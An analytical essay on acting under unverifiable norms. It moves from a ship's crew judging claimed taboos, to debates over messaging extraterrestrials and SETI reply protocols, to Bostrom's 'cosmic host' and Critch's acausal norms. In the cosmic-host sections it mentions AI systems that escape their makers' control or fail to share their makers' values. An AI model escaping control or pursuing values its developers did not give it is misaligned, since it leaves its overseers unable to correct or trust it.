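Suppose that 5% of the springs on a coast are really taboo, and that their owners always say so. If 2% of the other owners falsely claim a taboo, a claim is true about 72% of the time. If all of them do, a claim is true only 5% of the time, and the crew learns nothing from hearing one. But 5% is still above the break-even probability of 4.8%, so a crew with a week's water would rationally avoid every spring and never get a drink from any of them.

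A crew with nearly dry casks has a break-even probability of 67.7%, so it should ignore claims of a taboo once more than about 2.5% of the owners without one lie about having one. This harms people with a real taboo, because the crew no longer believes them.

One defence is to watch whether the claimants respect the taboo themselves. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declared policy on a sacred value is only a stated preference, which people's actual choices may contradict. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that deference to such values must decline as the stakes rise, because people can't honour every sacred cause no matter what they have to give up. A claimant who draws water from the spring every morning is therefore suspect. But many real taboos apply only to strangers, to one sex or in certain seasons, so this test would sometimes reject a true claim. Watching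 also takes time that a thirsty crew may not have.

The newcomer could also agree to stay away on condition that the claimant does too. A claimant who sincerely holds the taboo already avoids the spring and loses nothing by agreeing, while one who invented it to keep the water for himself would lose that water. This condition doesn't help with taboos that let insiders use the place, and a sincere claimant may resent having to bargain over the taboo.

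Offering money would be a sharper test of whether a taboo is real. If the results of Ginges and colleagues carry over, a liar would take the money and a true believer would be furious. Unfortunately, this means the offer would insult people who really hold the taboo.

A newly arrived crew could deter liars by occasionally ignoring a claimed taboo. Suppose a false claimant gains 10 whenever the crew yields and loses 100 in trade if the crew lands and exposes him. He loses on average if the crew ignores more than one claim in eleven. But the crew can't tell which claims are true, so it will also break about one real taboo in eleven. Landing on forbidden ground is 295 worse than staying aboard, so this policy loses about 27 for each true claim. Always yielding loses 15 for each false one. The policy is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be nearly two false claims for every true one and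 L is 300. It isn't worthwhile if one breach could start a war.

Asking a third party avoids the breach, but the third party may have its own motive to lie. Neighbours may deny a real taboo in the hope that the crew will break it and bring trouble on their rivals. Several informants who don't get on with one another are better than one, if the crew can find them and understand their answers.

Finally, the newcomer can limit how much it will give up for any claim it can't check. This caps its losses, but if liars learn the limit, they will ask for slightly less. And if obeying a real taboo would mean giving up more than the limit, the people who hold it will see the newcomer hear their warning, decide that it would have to give up too much, and break the taboo.

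## Whether to send messages to extraterrestrials

People have argued about whether to send radio messages to other stars more thoroughly than about any other case of acting toward an unknown intelligence. Nobody has ever detected an extraterrestrial civilisation, so the senders don't know whether one exists, what it forbids, whether it would notice them or how it would respond. Unlike a crew that doubts a claim about a taboo, they have no neighbours to ask, and they have no behaviour to observe.

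The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for signs of other civilisations. Messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) deliberately transmits signals in the hope that someone will receive them. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev counted four messaging projects up to 2003, three of which he had worked on. The first was a three-minute transmission in 1974 from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to a star cluster about 24,000 light years away. The other three used a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea to send messages to 15 nearer stars. The closest of these is 32.8 light years away, so no message can arrive before the 2030s. No reply can reach us before the 2060s, so the lack of trouble so far is no evidence that the messages were harmless.

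### What contact might bring

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. The benefits range from learning that we aren't alone to getting help with hunger or disease. In the neutral outcomes, the extraterrestrials hide from us, ignore us or broadcast nothing we can use. The study lists many harms but gives no probabilities, so the length of the list doesn't show that harm is likely.

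Baum and his co-authors expect any civilisation we contact to be far more advanced than ours, since we have had radio for only about a century. The outcome would then depend mostly on what that civilisation wanted. They distinguish selfish beings, who value only their own interests, from universalist ones, who give equal weight to whatever they value wherever it occurs.

Universalist extraterrestrials would not favour themselves, but they could still harm us. If they value the number of lives, they might conclude that Earth's resources could support more lives without us. If they value ecosystems, they might remove humanity to save the rest of the planet. According to the study, a few humans have argued for something similar. If they value civilisations, they would prefer ours to survive, but they might destroy it to protect others from our expansion, and they would have a reason to strike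 early, before we spread and became harder to stop. They might also know about our conduct even if we sent no message, because greenhouse gases change how Earth's atmosphere looks from a distance.

The argument assumes that we are damaging something these beings value, that they can stop us, and that they think we won't change. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A warning travels at the speed of light and takes far less effort than an attack, so beings who regretted having to destroy us would have good reason to try one first. They might skip it if they thought it would only help us prepare.

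### Which harms involve norms

Most of the harms on the list have nothing to do with breaking a rule.

| Harm | Does it involve a norm we might break? |
|---|---|
| Selfish beings eat, enslave or attack us | No |
| Impartial beings take our resources or clear us away to build something | No, they act on a principle but we haven't violated it |
| Impartial beings see us as a threat to ecosystems or other civilisations | Possibly |
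| Visitors bring disease or invasive species, or crush us by accident | No |
| Their runaway AI, self-replicating probes or physics experiments destroy us | No |
| Their messages carry a computer virus, dangerous biology or demoralising ideas | No |

Even the third row involves a norm only if these beings expect others to leave ecosystems alone and would enforce that expectation. They might instead remove us as a gardener removes slugs, without holding us to any standard. Behaving better could save us in either case, but an apology or a plea of ignorance could help only in the first.

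In the ecosystem case, the violation would be the damage to the Earth, and a message would only draw attention to it. Staying silent would lower the chance that anyone noticed but wouldn't undo the damage. Baum and colleagues therefore advise against sending evidence of rising carbon dioxide, lost species or rapid expansion. They also advise against denying any of it, in case the recipients already know and catch us lying, and they count the risk as one more reason to cut emissions. They advise leaving out human biology and beginning with mathematics for a different reason, to avoid helping a malicious recipient design a weapon.

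Sending a message could break a rule against calling out to strangers, if one exists. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, suggest that cautious civilisations might settle into a norm of silence. They also report the opposite idea from Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who favours messaging. He suggests that others may be keeping quiet out of respect until a newcomer announces that it wants to talk, in which case our silence would prolong theirs.

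### How far our signals reach

Earth already emits radio waves that a distant listener could pick up. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, compared this leakage with deliberate messages. The distance at which a listener can detect a signal is proportional to

√(P × G / (B × ν))

where P is the transmitter's power, G measures how tightly the antenna focuses the beam, B is the range of frequencies the signal occupies and ν is its frequency. Squeezing the power into a narrow range of frequencies makes a signal detectable much further away, but the signal then carries little information.

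The table gives their rough figures for a listener whose antennas have a total area of one square kilometre. The last column compares the volumes of space in which a listener could detect each signal, allowing for how often the transmitter is on.

| Signal | Reach in light years | Volume (Arecibo tone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and broadband television | 0.03 | less than 10⁻¹¹ |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 | 0.03 |
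| American military radar | 60,000 | 0.1 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow tone | 200,000 | 1 |
| Arecibo radar, broadband | 4.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Evpatoria radar, narrow tone | 20,000 | 0.0003 |
| Lone Signal messages | 1.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The reach listed for the military radar looks wrong. The formula gives about 3,000 light years for the listed power, focus and frequencies, although the volume in the last column fits the formula. With either figure, this radar reaches much further than television.

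Lone Signal was a project that let members of the public contribute messages to extraterrestrials. Its signals would become undetectable before reaching even the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light years away. The project paid for the study and asked for its transmitter to be included, though the researchers state that they worked independently. They conclude that messages weaker than Earth's radio leakage add no meaningful risk, may help to educate the public and should continue. That conclusion suits the funder, but the same figures suggest that its messages are unlikely to be received.

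For stronger messages they set out the calculation without filling it in:

Value of messaging = (chance of detection × average value of the response × Λ) + side benefits − expense

Λ is 1 if civilisations last long enough for signals to pass between them, and 0 if they don't. Nobody knows whether the average value of the response is positive or negative. The number of civilisations in the galaxy is almost as uncertain. The study tabulates estimates from one (only us) to 10,000, which would put the nearest about 2,500 light years away.

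Suppose the highest estimate is right and the 10,000 civilisations are spread evenly over 100 billion stars. The chance that any of Evpatoria's 15 target stars has one is then about 1.5 in a million. Even at those odds, if a civilisation there were certain to receive the message and had a 1% chance of responding by killing 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 120 deaths. An equal chance of a reply that saved 8 billion people would cancel this out.

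The rarity of civilisations can't settle the dispute, because it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss by the same factor. If staying silent only means missing the possible gain, and the possible loss is a thousand times as large, the break-even probability of a harmful response is about 0.1%, however rare civilisations are. Rarity makes the side benefits and the expense more important, which helps explain why small educational projects are easier to defend than large transmitters.

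### The case for sending

Zaitsev called the fear of transmitting "METI-phobia" and accused those who have it of a double standard, because military radars in the United States and Russia have been running day and night since the 1960s. He argued that anyone powerful and aggressive enough to worry about has already found us or soon will, whether or not we send messages.

This argument is fairly good against the fear of being discovered. If there is a 90% chance that a civilisation has already noticed us, a message can raise that by at most ten percentage points. But the figure varies from star to star. Radar beams are narrow and sweep past a given star briefly, but a message can target that star for hours. Television carrier waves go in nearly all directions but reach only about 50 light years, and several of Evpatoria's targets are further away. Leakage may also fade, because digital broadcasting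 puts less power into the carrier wave. City lights and the composition of the atmosphere would still reveal us to a good enough telescope.

The signals we leak into space are much less relevant if the danger is breaking a rule. Extraterrestrials might tolerate overhearing us but resent a deliberate message, or they might equally think that sending one was polite. We can't infer which from our leakage, which only reveals to them that we exist.

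Zaitsev's second argument is that SETI makes no sense if every civilisation only listens. That is an exaggeration, since researchers now also look for waste heat, artefacts and other traces not meant as messages. It also doesn't follow that we should be the ones to transmit, since each civilisation may prefer that another take the risk. Vakoch answers that the youngest civilisations should go first. According to the summary of his view in Haqq-Misra (2018), *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, older civilisations may have stopped leaking radio and may not transmit either, but they should already know about us.

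Zaitsev also thought it was worth telling extraterrestrials that they aren't alone, though he admitted that this reason would persuade few people. It holds only if they would welcome the news. In *Can You Ever Really Know an Extraterrestrial?* (Nautilus, 2014), the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf imagines an isolated village that finds a signpost reading "We Are Here" and ruins itself with rumours and barricades. He worries mainly about humanity, but adds that messages could endanger the recipients too.

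### The case for silence

The physicist Stephen Hawking compared contact with extraterrestrials to Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Hickman and Boatright extend the comparison to Neanderthals, giant sloths and rats on islands, and find that each encounter ended badly for one side. But they chose these cases as examples of tragedy, so the list can't show how often encounters go wrong. They also concede that every case involved physical contact between animals from Earth, and that none involved two unrelated species with human-level intelligence.

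The analogies are therefore weak evidence about aliens. People have tried to estimate the danger more directly from human history, with little success. According to *SETI in 2022* (2024), Caballero used humanity's record of warfare to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are hostile, and Taylor published a rebuttal of the method.

There are also reasons for optimism. Distance may limit contact to messages, in which case extraterrestrials would have little to gain by harming us. Baum and colleagues argue that a civilisation whose numbers kept growing exponentially would already have filled the galaxy, and that because we see none, any that exist may be less hungry for resources. However, they also consider a civilisation that expands only as fast as it can sustain, which would be just as dangerous when it got here.

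A better argument for silence, which doesn't assume that aliens are hostile, is that a radio message can't be recalled and the worst outcome would affect everyone, though most people have had no say. Waiting also does little harm. An exchange with someone 50 light years away takes a century, so studying planets for 20 years first would mean an answer after 120 years instead of 100. That delay would probably not matter even in an emergency, because an answer to an appeal for help would come far too late for most emergencies anyway. The strongest objection is that the delay may never end, because study may never tell us how extraterrestrials would react.

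### Does the halting problem make the risk undecidable?

Haqq-Misra tries to turn that reply into a proof. He argues that, before we detect extraterrestrials, no procedure can determine whether contact would bring humanity net benefit or net harm. He relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

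Haqq-Misra's proof starts with a machine that takes in everything we know and works out whether contact would be beneficial or harmful. The machine begins in an undecided state and moves to a second state if the answer is "beneficial" or a third if it is "harmful". A second machine stops if and only if the first reaches an answer, so deciding whether the first will answer means deciding whether the second will stop. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable in general, and Haqq-Misra concludes that the question about contact is undecidable too.

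This reduction goes in the wrong direction. To prove a problem undecidable, one has to show that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that his problem can be restated as a question about whether some machine stops, which is also true of easy problems. For example, one could build a machine that stops once a prime-checking program has determined whether 91 is prime. The same argument would imply that nobody can determine whether 91 is prime, but it isn't, because 91 = 7 × 13.

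One can repair the proof by considering every conceivable civilisation and supposing that each runs some program, attacks us if the program ever stops, and otherwise helps us. A procedure that correctly predicted the behaviour of all such civilisations would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. But this only rules out a procedure that works in every possible case, and we need an answer only for the civilisations that actually exist, if there are any.

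The halting problem is undecidable in general, but we can still answer it for particular programs. A program that prints "hello" once and ends, for example, clearly stops. Undecidability doesn't rule out estimating a probability either. If 950 of the last 1,000 programs written by a class of students stopped within a minute, it's reasonable to estimate a chance of about 95% that the next one will too.

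We have no such sample of extraterrestrials. The problem is a lack of data, which leaves us with vague probabilities like those the thirsty crew faced, and it has nothing to do with computation. The difference matters because Haqq-Misra uses his proof to reject a moratorium on messaging until we know more. He argues that no research short of detecting extraterrestrials could resolve the question, so the moratorium would amount to a ban until SETI succeeded. But waiting can be worthwhile even if research only shows that one answer is more likely. In 2013, he and his co-authors suggested that studying other planets might tell us something about whether to transmit. He may still be right that the evidence will be too thin to change anyone's mind, but his proof doesn't support that forecast.

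### Three policies

Haqq-Misra then sets out three policies, each based on a different assumption about the average value of contact.

Precautionary malevolence is the position that we should assume contact would do net harm, and so shouldn't transmit until SETI succeeds. This resembles the precautionary principle. In a stricter version, we would wait until humanity had matured morally, even if we had already received a signal. Haqq-Misra asks why anyone would then bother to search. One answer is that merely detecting another civilisation would be a benefit, according to the 2011 study he co-wrote.

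Assumed benevolence is the view that transmitting would bring net benefits, mostly because advanced civilisations should already know about us and haven't harmed us. On this view, we should transmit if the expected benefit justifies the expense. Haqq-Misra adds that we will be able to choose better targets as we learn more about nearby planets, so even someone who holds this view might wait.

Preliminary neutrality is the assumption that contact has an average value of zero. On that assumption, the only concern about messaging is its financial cost, so anyone willing to pay may continue until SETI or METI succeeds. After that, all messaging should stop while the world discusses what to do.

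The third policy is still a guess, because an average of exactly zero means that the possible harms and benefits cancel out. In the terms used for the crew, it puts the probability of harm at the break-even point. Haqq-Misra cites the lack of any response to past messages as evidence for neutrality, but the messages in Zaitsev's table were all still on their way in 2018.

### Twenty groups with transmitters

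Any group with a powerful enough transmitter can send a message on behalf of everyone, although the argument so far has treated humanity as a single newcomer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why letting each group decide for itself is a problem even if every group wants only what is best for all. The group that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so harmful initiatives go ahead too often, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

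Suppose that a message would be harmful and that each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of judging it safe. The probability that at least one group sends it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Each group is right 95% of the time, but the message will probably still be sent. That probability is lower if the groups read the same papers and make the same mistakes, and it falls to 5% if their judgements always agree.

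Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity to counter the unilateralist's curse by discouraging anyone from acting alone. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* lists three remedies, which are to deliberate with the others first, use a group procedure to decide, or adopt a norm of deferring to the others. Requiring a second group to agree would cut the 64% chance of a mistaken transmission to about 26%, and requiring three groups in all would cut it to under 8%. Requiring all 20 to agree would make a mistaken transmission almost impossible. But if each group also had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial message, at least one would block it 64% of the time under that rule.

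A group can also correct for the curse by treating the others' refusals as evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds that a message is harmful, and each group is right 95% of the time. If it judges the message safe and learns that one other group judged it harmful, the two judgements cancel out and the odds are still even. If two others judged it harmful, the probability of harm is 95%, and the group should not send it.

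One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the consensus. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a serious objection to conformity in general, but it is weaker for messages to extraterrestrials, because nobody can recall a radio signal, whereas people could abandon or correct many past initiatives once they saw the results. The curse may also be worse in practice than in the model, since real senders may want publicity or customers as well as the common good.

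### The rules on messages and replies

The main rules on contact come from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body founded in 1960. In 1989 it adopted its first declaration on what to do after a detection. In 1995 its SETI committee prepared a draft on sending communications, and in 2010 the committee shortened the main declaration.

A task group began another revision in 2022. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the clause on replies was among the most disputed. The October 2024 draft was stricter about replying than the 2010 text, while the August 2025 draft had milder wording, proposed for discussion. The September 2025 draft again included an instruction to researchers not to reply before international consultations.

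The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) keeps that rule. If researchers confirm a detection, they should take part in consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies on whether to answer and what to say. Until those consultations finish, "no reply should be sent". The Academy has left the procedure to a separate agreement.

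In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes a reply as a decision for all of humanity and says the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners. "Involved" is a generous description, because Garrett and colleagues report inviting over 350 people to comment on the August draft and receiving 30 responses to the main form.

The declaration doesn't cover messages sent before a detection. A footnote calls them a "separate and distinct subject", and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) states that no policy currently guides or limits them. A group would therefore break the Academy's principles by answering a confirmed signal without consultation, but not by messaging a star from which no signal has been detected.

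Before a detection, the chance that any particular star has listeners may be one in ten million, so both the expected harm and the expected benefit of messaging it are small. Once we receive a message, that chance is close to one for the star the message came from, and we know there is somebody to offend. This justifies a stricter rule for replies, even though we would know more by then, but it doesn't justify having no rule at all for large and repeated transmissions to many stars.

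Even the rule on replies is voluntary. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes such proposals as unenforceable and argues for stronger global institutions, but acknowledges that nobody will build them just in case we find aliens. The declaration also asks discoverers to publish their findings openly, which would let others check the claim but also show them where to point a transmitter. If 100 groups could then reply, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful reply safe and sending it, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be more than 99%. Hickman and Boatright warn in The Space Review's *Stranger danger* that a state might abandon a shared policy of restraint to gain an advantage by making contact first.

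Some people would allow a reply only if we had deciphered the signal, knew that it was meant for us and judged it benign. This is sensible if the main danger is a hostile sender, but a friendly one might expect an answer and take our silence as an insult. Consulting internationally before we reply needn't cause that problem, as long as the consultations eventually end. A sender 50 light years away can't expect to hear from us in less than a century, and ten years of debate at the United Nations would extend the wait to 110 years.

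## Deferring to powerful agents that have never been observed

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity may have reason to respect the norms even of agents that our signals will never reach. He calls them the cosmic host, meaning whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of existence. Humanity would be the newcomer and the host would be the norm-holder. The paper is a draft outline that explores the idea and does not claim to cover every relevant factor.

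### The argument for deference

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several ways. If we live in a computer simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. Some theories in physics imply that there are other universes, and many religions hold that there are gods. Even if people only build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) later, it would count as a host.

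Members of the host may care about places they don't control. Bostrom compares them to parents who could legally inject their child with a serum that would make the child want to take over the family farm. The parents might decline to do so and still hope that the child chooses the farm. A simulator or a god could refrain from intervening for similar reasons. Agents too far away to affect us directly could predict our conduct and, depending on the prediction, help or harm something we care about in their own region. We might also meet some of them later.

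These agents may also share norms. Advanced civilisations might develop similar values, negotiate with their neighbours or coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies can want a common rule. For example, two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

If such norms exist, respecting them is prudent because the host may affect our interests. Bostrom adds moral reasons. The norms might be part of what morality is, or the host might know more about morality than we do. Ordinary consideration for others may also require us to respect them. For example, if several passengers in a sleeping compartment have asked to keep the window open, another passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

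He concludes that humility is appropriate, and that any superintelligence we build should become a good citizen of this larger society. For example, we shouldn't decide that every civilisation deserves one vote and then insist on it. Even our way of reaching decisions might give offence, since "Game theory may be morally suspect." If so, using the break-even formula could itself violate a norm, as it can when human sacred values are involved.

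### Delay as a possible offence

Bostrom suggests that the host may not want us to delay building superintelligence, even though humility sounds like a reason to go slowly. The host's norms probably have little influence on Earth now, because we often don't know what they require and have little power beyond our planet. A superintelligence might discover the norms and be able to act on them. If the host wants that, it may object to delays that make superintelligence less likely ever to be built, and humanity would in effect have an obligation that it could break by holding back.

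A delay could matter to the host in three ways. The passing of time itself probably doesn't matter to it, although about 60 million people die every year, which would count if the host cares about them. Timing might also affect what sort of superintelligence we build, but Bostrom can't tell whether a delay would make the result better or worse for the host. That leaves the chance that superintelligence never arrives because extinction or permanent stagnation comes first.

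He thinks most delays would increase this chance, some more than others. If a developer with a year's lead pauses for six months to check its safety work, rivals will eventually catch up and the pause will end. If world leaders impose a six-month ban on advanced AI, opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may grow, which could make it permanent.

All this assumes that the delay changes nothing else, but people who want a pause usually expect it to do more than delay. Suppose that without a pause there is a 95% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that, if built, it is friendly to the host. With a pause, the figures are 90% and 60%. A host that values a friendly superintelligence at 100, an unfriendly one at −100 and none at 0 would welcome the pause, which raises the expected value from 0 to 18. A host that values even an unfriendly one at 60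 would slightly prefer no pause, because the pause lowers the expected value from 76 to 75.6. Bostrom accepts that the host may prefer us to learn how to control such systems first, provided that the delay doesn't significantly increase the risk of never building one and that the result is friendly enough to the host.

Bostrom also argues that the host has little to lose from a superintelligence that shares its aims. If the host preferred that no such machine existed, the machine would work this out and shut itself down. But shutting down doesn't help if the host has a taboo against creating such a machine, because we would already have broken it. Bostrom notes that never creating something could differ in value from creating it and later switching it off.

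### Five assumptions about the host

The argument depends on at least five assumptions. The host's members must be rational in a sense we can recognise, be able to coordinate, and have preferences about places beyond their own. Those preferences must give us reasons to comply, and we or our machines must be able to discover them.

The assumption of rationality is weakest for distant life. Octopuses and dolphins solve problems well without anything like human institutions, and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution has no general tendency to produce human-like intelligence. Capable aliens might have nothing we would recognise as a norm. The assumption is safer for simulators, since they must at least be able to plan and build computers.

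Coordination is difficult because nothing travels faster than light. A proposal would take about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, and neighbours might only be able to check what happened near their shared border. Agents who can't communicate at all might still coordinate "acausally", with each picking its policy by reasoning about how the others will choose.

Suppose two civilisations will never meet, but each can give up something it values at 1 to produce something the other values at 3. If they reason identically, they will make the same choice, so each gains 2 if it gives and nothing if it doesn't. If their choices are less closely linked, giving is worth 3c − 1, where c is how much one civilisation's giving raises the probability that the other gives. This is positive only if c is above one third. Causal decision theorists reject this argument because one civilisation's gift doesn't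 cause the other's. Even if they are wrong, the argument applies only to agents who reason alike, and we don't know whether the host reasons like us.

The host might also have no interest in what we do. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have suggested that advanced civilisations may lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. The futurist John Smart thinks they turn inward and avoid sending messages, because messages would make the recipients too much alike. A single civilisation with wide ambitions would be enough to have a large influence, as the usual reply points out, but its ambitions would not be a shared norm.

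Even widely shared preferences might not bind us morally. A robber's demand gives his victim a reason to hand over the wallet but no duty to do so. Similarly, a rule that rests only on the host's greater power would give us a reason to comply but no duty. Powerful civilisations outside the host might also hold contrary norms, and then we would need to know whether they or the host could affect us more in order to act prudently.

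If each of the five assumptions has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Nobody has a good way to estimate these chances, and a defender of deference could reply that 3% is enough when the stakes are so high. But the newcomer can't work out what the norms are from a 3% chance that some exist.

### Deferring without instructions

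The main objection to deference as a guide to action is that we often don't know what cosmic norms require, which Bostrom concedes. The passenger in the sleeping compartment can defer because the others have asked him to leave the window open. If nobody had spoken, as in humanity's case, he would not know whether to open or shut it, however humble he was.

He has several partial answers. One is to keep resources and options available until we know more. This counts against irreversible acts, but he adds that the norms may also apply to what we do now. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the host may dislike long delays. Another is to imagine how our moral views would look to observers with different cultural backgrounds or evolutionary origins. This can expose some local prejudices, though the imagined observers can only know what we know.

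The host probably also likes newcomers who cooperate and don't want everything for themselves. Bostrom thinks human values are suitable here, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore prefer that we succeed in giving our AI systems human values. But his appendix also describes a host made up mostly of AI systems that failed to share their makers' values. That host might prefer that we fail too if such systems all end up with the same goal, but that we succeed if they tend to have competing goals. Deferring to the host could therefore require opposite actions, depending on facts that nobody knows.

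The remaining answer is to build a superintelligence and let it find out. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports a small experiment that bears on this indirectly. It used written principles to try to steer language models toward the host's presumed interests in 30 scenarios. Google's Gemini followed the principles, even after the experimenter removed everything about aliens and simulations and left only abstract decision theory. OpenAI's models still tended to favour reducing suffering, and Anthropic's favoured human interests. Most of the results come from samples of only three.

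The test measured whether models obeyed a prompt, and these models are not superintelligences, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would discover, though greater intelligence can't replace missing observations. The models had different defaults, so the test also gives no support to the hope that capable reasoners will agree about cosmic norms on their own.

### Norms that may be easy to guess

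Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, had already suggested a way round this problem. He imagines a society of civilisations that can't communicate but can reason about which norms most of them would accept. In stories about such societies, the civilisations often run detailed simulations of one another. Critch thinks they could reach agreement with far less computation by writing arguments, and that moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly similar.

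Payor's Lemma, a short result in logic, shows that reasoning about other people's reasoning needn't go on forever. Let x be the statement "every party upholds the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Each party adopts the policy in line 3 and upholds the norm if it is provable that □x implies x.

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone
2. □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from a provable statement is also provable
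3. □(□x → x) → x, the parties' policy
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), because we have just proved line 4
6. x, from lines 3 and 5

The parties therefore uphold the norm without simulating anyone. But the proof works equally well if x is an arbitrary norm, such as one against eating fish on Tuesdays. It shows how parties with the right policy could agree on a norm, but not which norm they would choose.

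Critch thinks that many civilisations would accept norms of respecting boundaries, because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. A norm that visitors should get your consent before entering your home protects a boundary, unlike a norm that people should copy each season's fashions. Similarly, aliens should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth.

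He also expects a norm against making norms impossible to discover in the time allowed. This would greatly help a newcomer, but a norm-holder that wants no visitors might be content with rules that visitors can't discover.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* finds the role of boundaries somewhat plausible but says Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to support it. The reviewer's sharper objection is that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we don't know, in which case we would be breaking a norm against them without knowing it existed. It is also unclear who belongs to this society. Humans may be too primitive to count, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as a species that others needn't treat well.

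One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked why civilisations would adopt norms instead of merging their goals. Critch answered that merging would also need rules about boundaries, for instance to stop a party from exaggerating its desires to gain a larger share. The commenter also suspected that much of this society might consist of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, which would make its norms even harder to predict.

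*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) develops the idea using focal points, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Two people who must meet in Paris and can't communicate will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks what very different civilisations would answer if each had to call stealing "good" or "bad" and all were trying to give the most common answer. He expects "bad", because civilisations struggle to grow if nobody can rely on keeping resources, and that argument is short enough for many to find. Even a civilisation that steals could recognise that "bad" is the most common answer.

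He admits that a short argument can mislead. Suppose 20% of civilisations say "bad" and 10% say "good", each for a simple reason, while 70% say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might then guess "bad" and be wrong.

Critch also argues that a civilisation that steals only from outsiders still recognises the norm against stealing among its own members. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* replies that such a civilisation would treat stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and that civilisations might agree that the first is bad and the second is good. The distinction matters a great deal to a newcomer, who is an outsider.

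Critch's approach gives some support to a few broad norms, such as not killing, stealing or breaking in, which a careful newcomer would probably follow anyway. The danger of opaque norms lies mostly in rules that vary for no obvious reason, like the "silly" rules about dress or feathers. A norm against spirals would be one of these. Respect for boundaries can also be hard to apply. For example, if visitors need consent to enter, it is unclear whether calling across the boundary to ask for it counts as entering.

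If Critch is right, the host may also be less demanding than Bostrom fears. Critch thinks that widely shared norms would allow local variation, and that it would be bad for one civilisation to force another to abandon its values. A host with such norms might dislike a long pause in AI development but would have little justification for punishing one.

### An opposite for every taboo

The debate over Pascal's wager offers a different reply to claims about unobserved norm-holders. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is wise to bet on God's existence, since an infinite reward outweighs anything the believer gives up. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way. The many-gods objection extends this to every possible god, including one that rewards only unbelievers. The wager then gives no reason to prefer one bet over another.

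The objection also applies to taboos. For every being that would punish an act, we can imagine another that would punish us for not doing it. In the crew's decision rule, p and L then describe the being that punishes the act, while q and M describe the one that punishes holding back. When p and q are tiny, acting is better under the rule if p × L − q × M is smaller than the ordinary advantage of acting, which is 5 in the table.

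| Case | p × L | q × M | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, equal losses | 1 in a million × 1 million = 1 | 1 in a million × 1 million = 1 | Act, because the taboos cancel |
| Slight evidence for the taboo on acting | 1.1 in a million × 1 million = 1.1 | 1 in a million × 1 million = 1 | Act, because a difference of 0.1 is too small to matter |
| Same evidence, losses 1,000 times larger | 1.1 in a million × 1 billion = 1,100 | 1 in a million × 1 billion = 1,000 | Hold back |
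| Equal chances, unequal losses | 1 in a million × 10 million = 10 | 1 in a million × 1 million = 1 | Hold back |

The taboos fully cancel only if p × L equals q × M. When they nearly cancel, the newcomer can still ignore them if the losses are moderate. If the losses are enormous, a tiny difference in probability can outweigh every ordinary consideration. If the losses are infinite, the comparison fails, as it did for the crew.

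Sometimes we have good reason to think that opposite taboos are equally likely. Nothing we know suggests that cosmic beings would prefer us to put on the left shoe before the right, or the reverse, so we can start with either. Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

For most important acts, unlike the shoes, opposite norms are not equally likely. A norm against destroying other civilisations seems likelier than one requiring it, since a society that required it would keep losing members. Defenders of Pascal's wager argue similarly that a god whom millions have worshipped is more likely to exist than one a philosopher has just made up. Tradition is weak evidence, but it is enough to break an exact tie.

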